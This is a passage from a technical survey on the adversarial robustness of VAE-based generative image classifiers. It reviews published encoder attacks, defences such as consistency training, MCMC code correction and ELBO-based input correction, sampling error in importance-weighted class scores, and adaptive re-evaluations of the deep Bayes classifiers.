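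Suppose a perturbed image has a log-likelihood of −100 under its true class, the best Gaussian gives an ELBO of −104, and the encoder's Gaussian gives −130. The approximation gap is then 4 and the amortisation gap is 26. Adjusting the Gaussian's mean and widths for this image could recover up to 26, but recovering the other 4 would require a richer family of distributions.

Fooling the encoder affects only the amortisation gap. The approximation gap depends on the decoder, the image and the variational family, so it would be the same with any encoder. An attacker could still exploit the approximation gap if it differed between classes, but only by changing the image in a way that changes the true posterior. The inference gap defined earlier is close to an amortisation gap, but for single codes instead of distributions. Because ABS relies on one code per class, it has its own version of the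 approximation gap, which no search over codes can remove.

### Attacks on VAE encoders

Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, imagined two people who save bandwidth by sending each other latent codes instead of images. An attacker gives the sender a picture of a kitten, and the receiver's decoder turns its code into something else. The team attacked VAEs and VAE-GANs (VAEs whose training also uses a network that tries to tell real images from generated ones) in three ways:

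- The classifier attack trains a new classifier on the codes, then perturbs the image until that classifier outputs the target label.
- The VAE-loss attack makes the perturbed image's reconstruction match the reconstruction of a target image.
- The latent attack makes the perturbed image's code match the target's code, measured by L2 distance.

In each case an optimiser minimised the attack's loss plus a penalty on the size of the perturbation. On MNIST, the classifier attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2% or less for every target digit, but the decoder often produced something other than the target. When the target was 4, the reconstructions mostly looked like fives, and none passed the automatic test for a 4. The latent attack worked much better on reconstructions, and almost every image aimed at 0 was reconstructed as a 0. So an attack can fool a classifier that takes codes as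 input without making the decoder produce the digit that the classifier predicts. This matters for generative classifiers because their scores come from the decoder.

On SVHN, the latent attack produced convincing zeros in about 85 of 100 reconstructions, and the VAE-loss attack did so in about 5. Kos and colleagues found no effective setting for the classifier attack on SVHN. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, both the latent and the VAE-loss attack usually produced a face resembling the target. These results concern reconstructions, and the perturbations were fairly large. On MNIST, the latent attack's perturbations had a mean L2 length of 2.96, about twice the limit of 1.5 that Schott and colleagues later used.

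Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, judged such attacks less effective. They also compared attacks on the code with attacks on the output, but without having to define success. For each pair of original and target images, they ran the attack with 51 different penalties on perturbation size. They then plotted the remaining distance to the target against the size of the perturbation and took the area under the curve, scaled so that 100 means almost complete resistance. The models were a fully connected VAE, a convolutional VAE, and DRAW, a recurrent VAE that can build up an image over several steps and can use attention to focus on one part at a time. The table gives averages over MNIST, SVHN and CelebA, with 20 image pairs from each.

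| Model | Resistance to attacks on the code | Resistance to attacks on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected VAE | 25 | 27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 27 | 33 |
| DRAW, 1 step, no attention | 19 | 27 |
| DRAW, 1 step, attention | 33 | 37 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 75 | 26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, attention | 95 | 47 |

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that recurrence and attention both make DRAW more resistant, but much of this apparent resistance came from the choice of attack objective. 16-step DRAW looks nearly invulnerable to attacks on the code. When the attack targets the output instead, its score falls from 95 to 47 with attention, and from 75 to 26 without it, which is no better than the plain VAE. A long recurrent computation may have been hard to attack through its codes.

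They also report that no attack reproduced the target image well without visibly distorting the input. Changing the label can be much easier, because an attacker on a generative classifier only has to make the reconstruction under the true class bad enough for another class to win. The collapse in accuracy that Kuzina and colleagues measured before refinement confirms this.

### Training the encoder to agree with the decoder

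If the encoder is unreliable away from the training images, one remedy is to train it on more images, and the decoder can generate them. Cemgil and colleagues showed that a standard VAE often fails to recognise its own output. When they repeatedly encoded and decoded a coloured digit, the image drifted instead of staying the same. Their Autoencoding VAE, or AVAE, adds this check to training:

1. Encode a training image to get a code z.
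2. Decode z to get a generated image.
3. Encode the generated image to get a second code z′.
4. Penalise the encoder if z′ is far from z.

The penalty comes from a Gaussian for z′ centred at ρz, with variance 1 − ρ². In the main experiments ρ was 0.975, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.22 per coordinate. The new terms treat the decoder as fixed, so training can't make the task easier by changing the images the decoder generates. Training doesn't require adversarial images, so it takes much less compute than the baseline, an earlier method called the smooth encoder that runs an attack during training.

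To measure robustness, Cemgil and colleagues used the test that Kuzina and colleagues later adopted, a PGD attack on the encoder together with a linear classifier of its codes. The results for digits on ColorMNIST, with convolutional networks, were:

| Encoder training | No perturbation | Limit 0.1 | Limit 0.2 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VAE | 93.8% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 1× |
| AVAE | 97.3% | 88.1% | 54.8% | 1.5× |
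| Standard VAE, then consistency training on generated images only | 94.1% | 72.8% | 20.8% | 1.5× |
| Smooth encoder, trained at limit 0.1 | 94.3% | 89.6% | 1.8% | 4× |
| Smooth encoder, trained at limit 0.2 | 95.7% | 92.6% | 87.3% | 4× |

An encoder trained without attacks was nearly as accurate at the 0.1 limit as one trained against attacks of exactly that size, and its accuracy fell more gradually as attacks grew larger. The improvement is surprising because the generated images lie close to those the decoder can produce, while adversarial images presumably don't. Cemgil and colleagues offer no formal guarantee.

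The results on CelebA are more mixed. At a limit of 0.1, accuracy was 85.2% for detecting baldness and 91.5% for moustaches, but 3.6% for smiling and 7.3% for lipstick. Few of the celebrities are bald or have a moustache, so a classifier that almost always predicts "no" would score well on those tasks and be hard to attack. Smiling and lipstick are far more evenly split, and the encoder offered almost no protection on those tasks.

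Consistency training also made the decoder slightly worse. On ColorMNIST, the generated images became less realistic, going from 12.4 to 15.5 on a standard measure where higher is worse. This matters for a generative classifier because the decoder supplies the class scores. Kuzina and colleagues also suspected a mistake in the earlier work, because their own ColorMNIST VAE had a reconstruction error of 261, against about 1,370 for these models. The standard VAE in Cemgil and colleagues' comparison had the same high error, so consistency training didn't cause the discrepancy.

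This repair changes the encoder's weights and adds nothing at test time, so PGD attacks the complete repaired system without any special adaptation. PGD may not have been strong enough, though. The results are also for a linear classifier on codes, and nobody seems to have tested whether consistency training keeps the amortisation gaps of separate class models small or equal under attack.

### Correcting the code at test time

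Kuzina and colleagues leave the encoder unchanged and use Markov chain Monte Carlo to adjust the code it produces. They hypothesise that an attack moves the code to a region of low posterior probability, and that the chain should move it back towards a region of higher probability.

They support this with a bound. Let x be the clean image, x′ the attacked one, and q_t(z|x′) the distribution of codes after t steps of the chain. Total variation distance, or TV, measures how much two distributions differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. The corrected codes differ from the encoder's codes for the clean image by at most

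$$TV\big[q_t(z|x'),\,p(z|x')\big] + \sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{KL}\big(p(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x')\big)} + \sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big)}$$

Running the chain for longer shrinks the TV term, in theory to zero. The middle term measures the difference between the true posteriors of the clean and attacked images, and goes to zero as the perturbation shrinks. The last term is the encoder's error on the clean image, which the chain cannot change. Kuzina and colleagues call it the approximation gap, but by Cremer and colleagues' definitions it also includes the amortisation gap, because it uses the trained encoder's output rather than the best approximation in the variational family.

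The bound gives a reason to expect some correction, but it doesn't establish how much. The result for the middle term holds only for perturbations close to zero, whereas an L∞ limit of 0.1 on MNIST allows perturbations with an L2 length of up to 2.8. If the encoder's error on the clean image reaches a KL divergence of 2, the last term alone is 1, so the bound rules nothing out.

In the experiments, the correction restored reconstructions much better than it restored labels. The team scored how similar the attacked image's reconstruction was to the clean image's, with 1 meaning identical. The attacker pushed the encoder's output as far as possible from its value for the clean image.

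| Data | Limit 0.1, before → after correction | Limit 0.2, before → after correction |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.70 → 0.88 | 0.36 → 0.76 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.59 → 0.66 | 0.47 → 0.54 |
| ColorMNIST | 0.36 → 0.96 | 0.19 → 0.90 |

On ColorMNIST at the 0.1 limit, correction almost fully restored the reconstructions, but digit accuracy after correction was only 16%, as reported earlier. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the accuracy figure came from a separate attack on the labels. Still, a good reconstruction score clearly can't be used in place of classification accuracy. AVAE's accuracy on nominally the same task was far higher, at 88.1%, even though its attacker targeted the complete system and the attacker here ignored the correction. The size of the difference is uncertain because the two teams used different VAEs and procedures.

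Kuzina and colleagues considered it reasonable to assume that an attacker could not account for the chain, because the correction needs the decoder and the attacker may not have it. A white-box attacker on a generative classifier does have it. They also tested an attack that included the chain, and found it much harder to disrupt reconstructions that way. Each gradient step ran a new chain that could take a different path, which made it difficult to settle on a perturbation. When very large perturbations were allowed, the attack began to change the digit itself, for instance turning a 4 into a 0. The attack's difficulty may mean that small perturbations can't defeat the chain, or only that gradients from individual runs are too noisy to direct the attack well. The test covered only reconstructions, so there is no result for an adaptive attack on the labels.

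### Changing the image to raise its ELBO

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Test-Time Defense with the Manifold Hypothesis*, corrected the image instead of the code. They trained a VAE together with a linear classifier on its codes, giving the classification loss a weight of 8. At test time, the defence searches for a small change to the input that raises its ELBO, then encodes and classifies the result. Like PGD, the search takes signed gradient steps within an L∞ limit, from 16 random starting points. The limit matched the attacker's: 50/255 (about 0.2) for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and 8/255 (about 0.03) for SVHN and CIFAR-10.

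The joint training is important. Yang and colleagues found that when an attack on this model changed the label to 2, the reconstruction often turned into a 2 as well. The reconstruction then no longer matched the input, which lowered the ELBO and gave the defence a mismatch to correct. In the classifier attack of Kos and colleagues, by contrast, the classifier had been trained separately and often disagreed with the decoder.

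Without the defence, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to below 0.5% on all four datasets. With it, the results were:

| Data | No attack, without → with defence | AutoAttack that ignores the defence | Attack that allows for the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% → 99.2% | 85.2% | 83.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.3% → 84.8% | 71.5% | 60.2% |
| SVHN | 95.3% → 86.3% | 73.5% | 64.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.8% → 78.0% | 58.8% | 47.4% |

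These results are unusually relevant because they measure classification accuracy on attacked images, including photographs. However, the defence lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 14 points. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be because generative models give high likelihoods to some images unlike their training data, so raising the ELBO sometimes moves an image in the wrong direction. The KL part of the ELBO also seems to matter, since accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack fell from 58.8% to 51.6% when the defence used only reconstruction error.

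The last column comes from the BPDA (Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation) attack. It runs the defence normally to get the corrected image, computes the classifier's gradient at that image, and applies the gradient to the original input as if the defence had changed nothing. This avoids differentiating through the whole correction, but the gradient is only approximate. It was still accurate enough to break the same defence on a standard autoencoder, reducing accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.7%. The VAE did much better, which suggests that the agreement between its classifier and decoder gives some real protection.

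Another attack was designed to fool the classifier while keeping the ELBO high, so that the defence would have little to correct. On Fashion-MNIST this weakened the attack and had no visible effect on accuracy after correction. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the best attack would differentiate through the correction, but they didn't run it because it needs second derivatives and a lot of compute. Their 47.4% on CIFAR-10 is therefore an upper bound that could be quite loose. The correction still depends on the encoder, since the ELBO it raises uses the encoder's output for the changed image.

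### When the encoder's own layers weaken the attack

Even an attacker with full access to an autoencoder may get poor gradients. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, attribute this to ill-conditioned layers, which stretch their input strongly in some directions and almost flatten it in others. The stretching factors are the singular values of the layer's weight matrix. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by each layer's matrix, so factors near zero can remove most of it. If three layers each shrink a component of the gradient to a hundredth of its size, only a millionth remains, and the attacker's optimisation stalls before it finds a damaging perturbation.

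Their attack, GRILL, adds routes for the gradient that avoid the worst layers. Let Δ_out be the change in the reconstruction and Δ_k the change in the output of layer k. GRILL maximises

$$\Delta_{out}\sum_k \Delta_k$$

By the product rule, its gradient is

$$\Big(\sum_k \Delta_k\Big)\nabla\Delta_{out} + \Delta_{out}\sum_k \nabla\Delta_k$$

If ∇Δ_out has almost vanished, the gradients from earlier layers, scaled by the size of Δ_out, still move the perturbation. Maximising only the sum, without Δ_out, gave a weaker attack.

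Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues tested five autoencoders, mostly with a single perturbation optimised to damage many images. On NVAE, a deep hierarchical VAE with many ill-conditioned layers, GRILL distorted reconstructions 38% to 57% more than existing attacks at the same L∞ limits. On DiffAE, an autoencoder with a diffusion decoder and one badly conditioned encoder layer, it distorted them 14% to 16% more. On two better-conditioned models, a β-VAE (a VAE with a heavier KL penalty) and a masked autoencoder, GRILL performed about as well as the best existing attack.

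They then defended the models with the Monte Carlo correction of Kuzina and colleagues, and adapted both GRILL and the strongest existing attack to account for it. GRILL's advantage grew to as much as 102% on NVAE and 78% on the β-VAE. The correction still reduced overall distortion. But Kuzina and colleagues had based their optimism about adaptive attacks on conventional attacks, and at least part of the resistance to those attacks probably came from poor gradients.

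Ill-conditioning may not be the whole explanation, because GRILL still had a large advantage under the defence on the β-VAE, whose layers were only mildly ill-conditioned. Backpropagating through a long, random correction could weaken gradients by itself, and GRILL would help with that too.

All of GRILL's autoencoder results concern reconstructions. They make it likely that earlier robustness figures for deep autoencoders are too high, but they don't show by how many percentage points of accuracy. AVAE's 88.1% and Yang and colleagues' 47.4% are both worth retesting with an attack of this kind. For a VAE-based generative classifier, the attacker could replace Δ_out with the loss on the class scores and take the Δ_k from the true class's encoder. The perturbation would then widen that class's amortisation gap even where the gradient of its score is close to zero.

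## What does sampling repair, and what errors does it add?

Drawing several codes from the encoder instead of one can correct a class score when the encoder is slightly wrong. But with only a few samples, the score varies randomly, and this caused one well-known classifier of this kind to mislabel unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time. Sampling also helps much less once an attacker has moved the encoder's distribution away from the codes that matter most to the score.

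### Averaging over codes and searching among them

The deep Bayes classifiers of Li, Bradshaw and Sharma average over random codes to estimate how probable an image is under each class. ABS uses its 8,000 random codes per class only to find a starting point for the optimiser.

An average over the encoder's codes needs a correction, because the encoder proposes some codes far more often than others. Importance sampling makes this correction by dividing each code's contribution by the probability density with which the encoder proposed it:

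$$\log p(x,y) \approx \log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{p(x,z_k,y)}{q(z_k|x,y)}, \qquad z_k \sim q(z|x,y)$$

The ratio w is the code's weight. Its expected value is exactly the quantity the classifier needs, because the encoder's density cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[w] = \int q(z|x,y)\,\frac{p(x,z,y)}{q(z|x,y)}\,dz = p(x,y)$$

The expected weight is the same for any encoder that gives at least some probability to every relevant code. But if the encoder is bad, an average of a few weights may be far from that expected value.

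Taking the logarithm of the average adds another error. Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, showed that the result is too low in expectation, because an underestimate lowers the logarithm more than an equal overestimate raises it. With one sample, the expected score is the ELBO. Adding samples never moves the expected score further from the true log-likelihood, and it converges there as K grows if the weights are bounded. The intuition, given in *Importance Weighting and Variational Inference* (2018), is that an average of more weights is less likely to be near zero, where the logarithm falls steeply.

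For small K, averaging over codes is similar to searching for the best one. The estimate never exceeds the log of the largest weight and never falls more than log K below it, which is 2.3 for ten samples. One or two good codes therefore tend to dominate an average of ten, and if all ten are poor, the estimate fails just as a search would. Unlike the best score in a search, which can't go down when the classifier tries another code, an average goes down when the new code is poor, and it can overshoot the true value when a rare good code turns up.

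### Why ten samples can be too few

Suppose that one in ten of the encoder's codes explains an image well, and that a good code has weight 9.1 and a bad one 0.1. The average weight is then 0.1 × 9.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 1. This average is the true likelihood, scaled to 1, so the correct score is log 1 = 0.

If the classifier draws ten codes, there is a 35% chance that all ten are bad, and the score is then log 0.1 = −2.3. The score is 0 with exactly one good code and 0.64 with two. On average the score is −0.60, which is too low, and it varies from one run to the next.

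Now suppose an attacker displaces the encoder so that only one code in a thousand is good. If the image's true likelihood is unchanged, the rare good codes must have a much larger weight, about 900, to keep the average at 1. The table gives the expected score and the chance that every sample is bad.

| Samples | Good codes 1 in 10: expected score | All bad | Good codes 1 in 1,000: expected score | All bad |
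|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.85 | 90% | −2.29 | 99.9% |
| 10 | −0.60 | 35% | −2.23 | 99% |
| 100 | −0.04 | under 0.01% | −1.87 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0% | −0.64 | 37% |

If good codes are a hundred times rarer, the classifier needs about a hundred times as many samples for the same accuracy. In the 1% of cases where ten samples include a good code, the score is too high by 4.5.

These errors matter because the classifier compares the scores of different classes. If a rival class's true score is 1.5 lower than the correct class's and is estimated exactly, the correct class loses whenever all ten of its own codes are bad. This happens 35% of the time before the attack and 99% after it, although neither class model has changed.

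The numbers in this example, where bad codes are 91 times worse than good ones, are small compared with those for a real image model. In the earlier example where a displaced code doubled the reconstruction distance from 3 to 6, the score fell by 13.5, a factor of about 700,000. An attack can also easily displace codes far enough to make good ones rare. If it moves the encoder's output by four widths in one coordinate, as in the earlier calculation, only about one sample in 740 lands within one width of the original value. With the same shift in two coordinates, only one in 550,000 does. *A Tutorial on VAEs* (2020) warns more generally that importance sampling may need a prohibitive number of samples when the encoder's distribution is too far from the true posterior.

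Burda and colleagues were less concerned about this, with good reason, because they wanted to train generative models. They argued that an encoder that puts only 20% of its samples in the right region may be good enough, and that taking the log limits the estimate's variance even when the raw weights vary widely. But an error of one or two units, which hardly matters in a log-likelihood of several hundred, can easily change which of two classes scores higher. If each sample has a 20% chance of landing in the right region, ten samples will all miss it about 11% of the time, separately for each class.

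### The deep Bayes classifiers

Li and colleagues built seven classifiers to test whether the structure of the generative model affects robustness. Each relates the image x, the label y and the code z in a different way. In the classifiers' names, G stands for generative and D for discriminative. F means fully connected, and B means that the code is a bottleneck through which all information between image and label must pass. The last letter is the variable the model generates first.

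| Name | Factorisation of p(x,z,y) |
|---|---|
| GFZ | p(z) p(y\|z) p(x\|z,y) |
| GFY | p(y) p(z\|y) p(x\|z,y) |
| GBZ | p(z) p(y\|z) p(x\|z) |
| GBY | p(y) p(z\|y) p(x\|z) |
| DFX | p(x) p(z\|x) p(y\|z,x) |
| DBX | p(x) p(z\|x) p(y\|z) |
| DFZ | p(z) p(x\|z) p(y\|z,x) |

ABS has the same structure as GFY. In DFX and DBX, the term p(x) is the same for every class and cancels, so their predictions don't depend on whether the image resembles anything in the training data. DFZ models the image, but it predicts the label with a network that takes the image directly as input.

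GBZ turned out to be the most robust in most tests, and it is also the least typical generative classifier of the four. Its image decoder never sees the class. Rearranging its factorisation gives

$$p(y|x) = \int p(y|z)\,p(z|x)\,dz$$

With perfect inference, GBZ would find the codes that could have produced the image, then use a small, ordinary network, p(y|z), to label each one. The quality of the reconstruction determines which codes are used, but the choice between labels depends on that network.

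All seven drew ten samples per class from an encoder that takes the class as an extra input. They therefore decode 100 codes per digit image, whereas ABS decodes 80,000 before its optimiser starts. Li and colleagues presented this smaller number as their method's main advantage over ABS, because it let them move beyond MNIST.

### The robustness they reported

The pixel-based experiments used MNIST, with 64 latent dimensions, and a two-class CIFAR-10 task, airplanes versus frogs, with 128. On unaltered airplane and frog images, the generative classifiers reached about 89% to 92% accuracy, against 95% to 97% for the discriminative ones. To keep the comparison fair, the team attacked only the 1,577 images that every model classified correctly. For reference, they also tested a Bayesian neural network, a discriminative network that averages its predictions over random dropout of its units.

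The table gives accuracy under two white-box attacks with L∞ limits on the perturbation. The momentum iterative method (MIM) resembles PGD but follows a running total of past gradients rather than only the latest one.

| Model | MNIST at 0.3, PGD | MNIST at 0.3, MIM | Planes/frogs at 0.05, PGD | Planes/frogs at 0.05, MIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFZ | 7.7% | 9.0% | 67.7% | 58.1% |
| GFY | 5.6% | 6.8% | 67.9% | 59.5% |
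| GBZ | 32.5% | 5.6% | 83.9% | 71.5% |
| GBY | 9.0% | 1.5% | 67.3% | 56.5% |
| DFX | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| DBX | 6.0% | 19.7% | 4.2% | 6.1% |
| DFZ | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Bayesian network | 0.5% | 0.1% | 19.7% | 18.7% |

On planes and frogs, all four generative classifiers did far better than the discriminative ones. The MNIST results are much less clear. GBZ seems to stand out under PGD, but MIM lowers its result to 5.6%, slightly below DBX's worst result of 6.0%. At the smaller limit of 0.1, the Bayesian network's worst result, 82.0%, was higher than GBZ's, 79.6%.

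The difference between PGD and MIM on GBZ is suspicious because the attacks are so similar. Sampling noise may explain it. Each gradient comes from a fresh set of random codes, and MIM adds up gradients over many steps, which averages some of that noise away.

The pixel-based models were too inaccurate on the full ten-class CIFAR-10 task, so Li and colleagues instead modelled the internal features of a pretrained VGG16 network, a standard image classifier with 93.6% clean accuracy. A class then scores well if the model can reconstruct the image's features under that class. Distances between features tend to match human judgements of similarity better than pixel distances do. With features from the ninth convolutional layer, GBZ kept 91.8% clean accuracy. PGD reduced this to 38.3% at a limit of 0.02 and 24.2% at 0.05, while VGG16 on its own fell to 0.6% and 0%. Features from a later, fully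 connected layer gave much weaker protection, with 6.1% accuracy at 0.02.

### The detectors

A generative classifier can also refuse to answer. Li and colleagues tested three rejection rules:

- Marginal detection rejects an image whose overall likelihood is too low.
- Logit detection rejects it if the likelihood under the predicted class is too low.
- KL detection rejects it if the label probabilities differ too much from those typical of training images in the predicted class.

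They set each threshold so that it rejected 5% of clean training images. On MNIST at a perturbation limit of 0.3, logit detection caught 92% to 99% of the successful PGD attacks on generative classifiers, and KL detection about 91%. On planes and frogs at 0.05, logit detection caught only 6% to 17%, and KL detection 33% to 40%. They blamed the squared pixel distance, which measures similarity between photographs poorly. With VGG features, KL detection caught over 90% of attacks on GBZ.

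They also designed an attack that accounted for the random codes. It treated each of the ten sets of codes as a separate classifier and lowered the true label's log probability in all of them together. On MNIST at a limit of 0.2, this reduced GBZ's accuracy from 57.4% to 35.5% and GBY's from 35.9% to 22.0%, so knowing about the sampling helped the attacker.

Penalising the attack for being detected produced a trade-off on MNIST. With a light penalty, GBZ's accuracy was 44.6% and logit detection caught 69.9% of the successful attacks. With a heavy penalty, detection fell to 11.5% but accuracy rose to 90.5%. Results on planes and frogs don't support Li and colleagues' reading of this trade-off as a sign that an attacker can't defeat the classifier and the detector together. At a limit of 0.1, the attack cut GBY's accuracy to 29.2% and the targeted logit detector caught only 1.8% of the successful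 attacks, so about 70% of the images were mislabelled and accepted. Li and colleagues suspected that these images lay in a "hole" close to the model's manifold, where the model wrongly gives images a high likelihood.

"Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?" checks for gradient masking with attacks that don't need the classifier's gradients. Perturbations built on a substitute network transferred badly. SPSA, which estimates gradients from small differences between the classifier's scores, left GBZ with 79.0% accuracy on MNIST, while PGD, which uses true gradients, left it with 29.7%. The paper concludes that gradient masking is unlikely because PGD was the stronger attack. But random codes also disturb the score differences that SPSA relies on, so the same noise may have weakened both attacks.

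### Chance errors on unaltered images

A year later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry re-examined GBZ along with twelve other defences. They used the released models for MNIST, with an L∞ limit of 0.3, and for CIFAR-10 with VGG features, with a limit of 8/255 (about 0.03). They worked from the code instead of the theory. For each class, it does the following:

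1. Draw ten codes from the encoder's distribution and decode each into an image and label probabilities.
2. Add up four terms for each code: the negative reconstruction error, the negative label loss (how badly the decoded label matches the class), the code's log density under the prior, and minus its log density under the encoder.
3. Exponentiate the ten totals, average them and take the logarithm.

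More PGD steps and more samples didn't help the attack much at first. Tramèr and colleagues then added random noise to each image and restarted many times, which brought MNIST accuracy below 50% after a few thousand tries. The errors came from variation in the scores given by the ten codes, not from the added noise. When they submitted the same unaltered digit repeatedly, the classifier still got it wrong 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could therefore resubmit an unaltered image until the classifier mislabelled it.

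If every image had a 5% chance of error on each try, 100 tries would produce at least one error for 99.4% of images, and a few thousand would do so for practically all of them. The chance of error probably varies widely between images, with some digits nearly tied between classes and others rarely misclassified. The 5% figure is also hard to reconcile with the original study, which reports a clean accuracy of about 97.5% for GBZ on MNIST, or a total error of 2.5%. The released model may have been noisier than the one in the published experiments, or the tested digits may have been harder than average.

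The robust accuracy of a randomised classifier depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Testing each perturbed image once measures accuracy against an attacker with one attempt per image, and also counts some chance errors as successful attacks.

### The attack on the label term

Tramèr and colleagues wanted perturbations that would work reliably, so they compared the four terms across classes. They found that only the label loss mattered, because the other three hardly differed between classes. This is unsurprising because GBZ uses the same image decoder and prior for every class, so their terms can differ only through the codes that the encoder proposes.

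They therefore ignored the rest of the score and used PGD to increase the label loss for the true class. To steady the gradients, they averaged over 100 codes instead of ten while building the perturbation, then tested it on the original ten-sample classifier. Accuracy fell below 5% on both datasets.

The KL detector was only slightly harder to get past. Trying to minimise its statistic directly was slow and failed. Perturbing the image to produce the same internal values as a clean image of another class worked much better, because any statistic computed from those values then looks normal too.

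| Attack | Tested against | MNIST | CIFAR-10 with VGG features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the label loss | classifier | accuracy below 5% | accuracy below 5% |
| The same images | KL detector | 20% detected | 10% detected |
| Match the decoded labels of a clean image from another class | both together | 90% success | 99% success |
| Match the VGG features of such an image | both together | not applicable | 100% success |
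| Raise the label loss with the random seed fixed, stop once both fail | both together | 100% success | not reported |

The 90% on MNIST is the attack's probability of success on each image, taken over the classifier's random draws. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that noise also caused the remaining 10% of failures. Fixing the random seed raised the success rate to 100% without changing the classifier's accuracy.

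For the MNIST classifier alone, the new attack added little, since MIM had already cut accuracy to 5.6% in the original study. The results changed more for the detector, which collapsed, and for CIFAR-10, where the original attacks had left accuracy somewhere between 24% and 44% at comparable limits. The re-evaluation also covers only GBZ. GFY and GBY have no label decoder, so an attack on that term can't be used on them directly, and nobody seems to have re-tested the planes-and-frogs models, where generative classifiers had their clearest lead.

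### What more samples would fix

Tramèr and colleagues point out that drawing more codes would fix the chance errors but take more computation. In the example with one good code in ten, the raw average has a standard error of 85% of the true value with ten samples, 27% with 100 and under 9% with 1,000. The score's downward bias, which comes only from taking the logarithm, shrinks even faster. Simply resubmitting an image would soon stop working as an attack on most images. Classifiers built on diffusion models involve a similar trade-off, because they score an image by adding random noise to it.

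Fixing the random seed takes less computation but repairs less. The same image then always gets the same label, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting it. But an image that would have been misclassified 10% of the time is now either always classified correctly or always misclassified, and overall accuracy doesn't improve.

Drawing more samples from a displaced encoder helps little, because every new code comes from the same wrong region. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to how rare the good codes are, and an attacker can make them hundreds of times rarer with a moderate push in a single coordinate. Random codes from the prior avoid this problem because their positions don't depend on the image, so the attacker can't move them. ABS can rely on them in eight dimensions, but they would be practically useless in the 64 or 128 dimensions of the deep Bayes models.

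Averaging over more codes may also help the attacker, because PGD follows the gradient of the class scores and averaging makes that gradient less noisy. GBZ's apparent advantage over related classifiers under PGD may have come partly from the same noise that makes it unreliable on clean images.

Better sampling also can't correct errors in the class model or in its input features. For example, the feature-matching attack on CIFAR-10 can change the pixels of a cat image until its VGG16 features nearly match those of a clean photograph of a dog. The generative classifier receives only these features, so it should classify the image as a dog even with unlimited samples and a perfect encoder. By the definitions used here, these are model failures, and they come mostly from VGG16, the discriminative network that computes the features.

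The cause of the MNIST errors is harder to identify. They may be inference failures, where the attack pushes the encoder's codes into a region in which the label decoder gives the wrong digit, although codes elsewhere explain the image better and would give the right one. Or the attack may have moved the true posterior too, in which case even perfect inference would give the wrong digit. The errors don't depend on an unlucky draw, since the perturbations were built with 100 codes and still worked on fresh sets of ten. But all those codes came from the attacked encoder. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator would have to score the perturbed digits with codes from another source, such as the clean image.

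### A later classifier on pretrained features

*A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification* (Zhao, Pisu and colleagues, 2024) returns to the idea of putting a VAE classifier on top of VGG features. The classifier models the original image as well as the features, and has two latent variables, z for ordinary variation and m for an adversarial perturbation. Training uses only clean images, with m set to zero. At test time, the classifier draws both variables from encoders and combines the samples in a deep Bayes-style estimate. Zhao, Pisu and colleagues don't say how many samples they use.

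The stated training objective includes the encoder for z but not the one for m, so it's unclear how the encoder for m could learn to recognise perturbations. If it stays untrained, sampling m from it at test time mainly adds another source of noise.

On clean images, the version with features from nine convolutional layers reached 92.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a similar version with twelve layers reached 70.1% on CIFAR-100. Both are far more accurate than a VAE classifier on raw pixels. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, clean accuracy was 47.3% with convolutional features only and 69.4% with a deeper extractor. Zhao and colleagues didn't test the Tiny-ImageNet models against attacks.

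Under PGD on CIFAR-10, they report accuracy above 80% at a perturbation size of 0.05 and about 50% at 0.1. The one-step gradient attack reduced accuracy by less than ten points on either CIFAR dataset at any perturbation size up to 0.2. These results are much better than those of GBZ on VGG features, which they included as a baseline. As in the deep Bayes study, features from shallower layers gave more robustness and slightly lower clean accuracy.

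The size of these perturbations is unclear. Zhao and colleagues state that PGD used the L2 norm. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, so an L2 length of 0.05 spread evenly changes each by 0.0009, or about a quarter of one brightness level out of 255. An L∞ limit of 0.05, as in the deep Bayes study, permits L2 lengths of up to 2.8. The plain VGG16 network's accuracy fell below 20% at sizes under 0.05, which would be surprising for such a small L2 change, so the limit may have applied to each colour value instead. The results can't safely be compared with those of other studies until someone confirms which norm was used.

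Zhao and colleagues used standard attacks, namely the one-step attack, its iterated form and PGD with 30 steps. They describe no attempt to average over the random codes, single out the most important term in the score or match the features of another class. They also do not cite the re-evaluation that had defeated GBZ, the closest existing design, four years earlier.

The feature-matching attack is an obvious one to try on the new classifier, which also depends on VGG features. It might work less well than it did on GBZ, because the class model must also account for the pixels, and a picture that still looks like a cat to a person should fit badly with the features of a dog. Experiments would have to test whether the pixel term carries enough weight to change the label, since one term can outweigh all the others, as the label loss did in GBZ.

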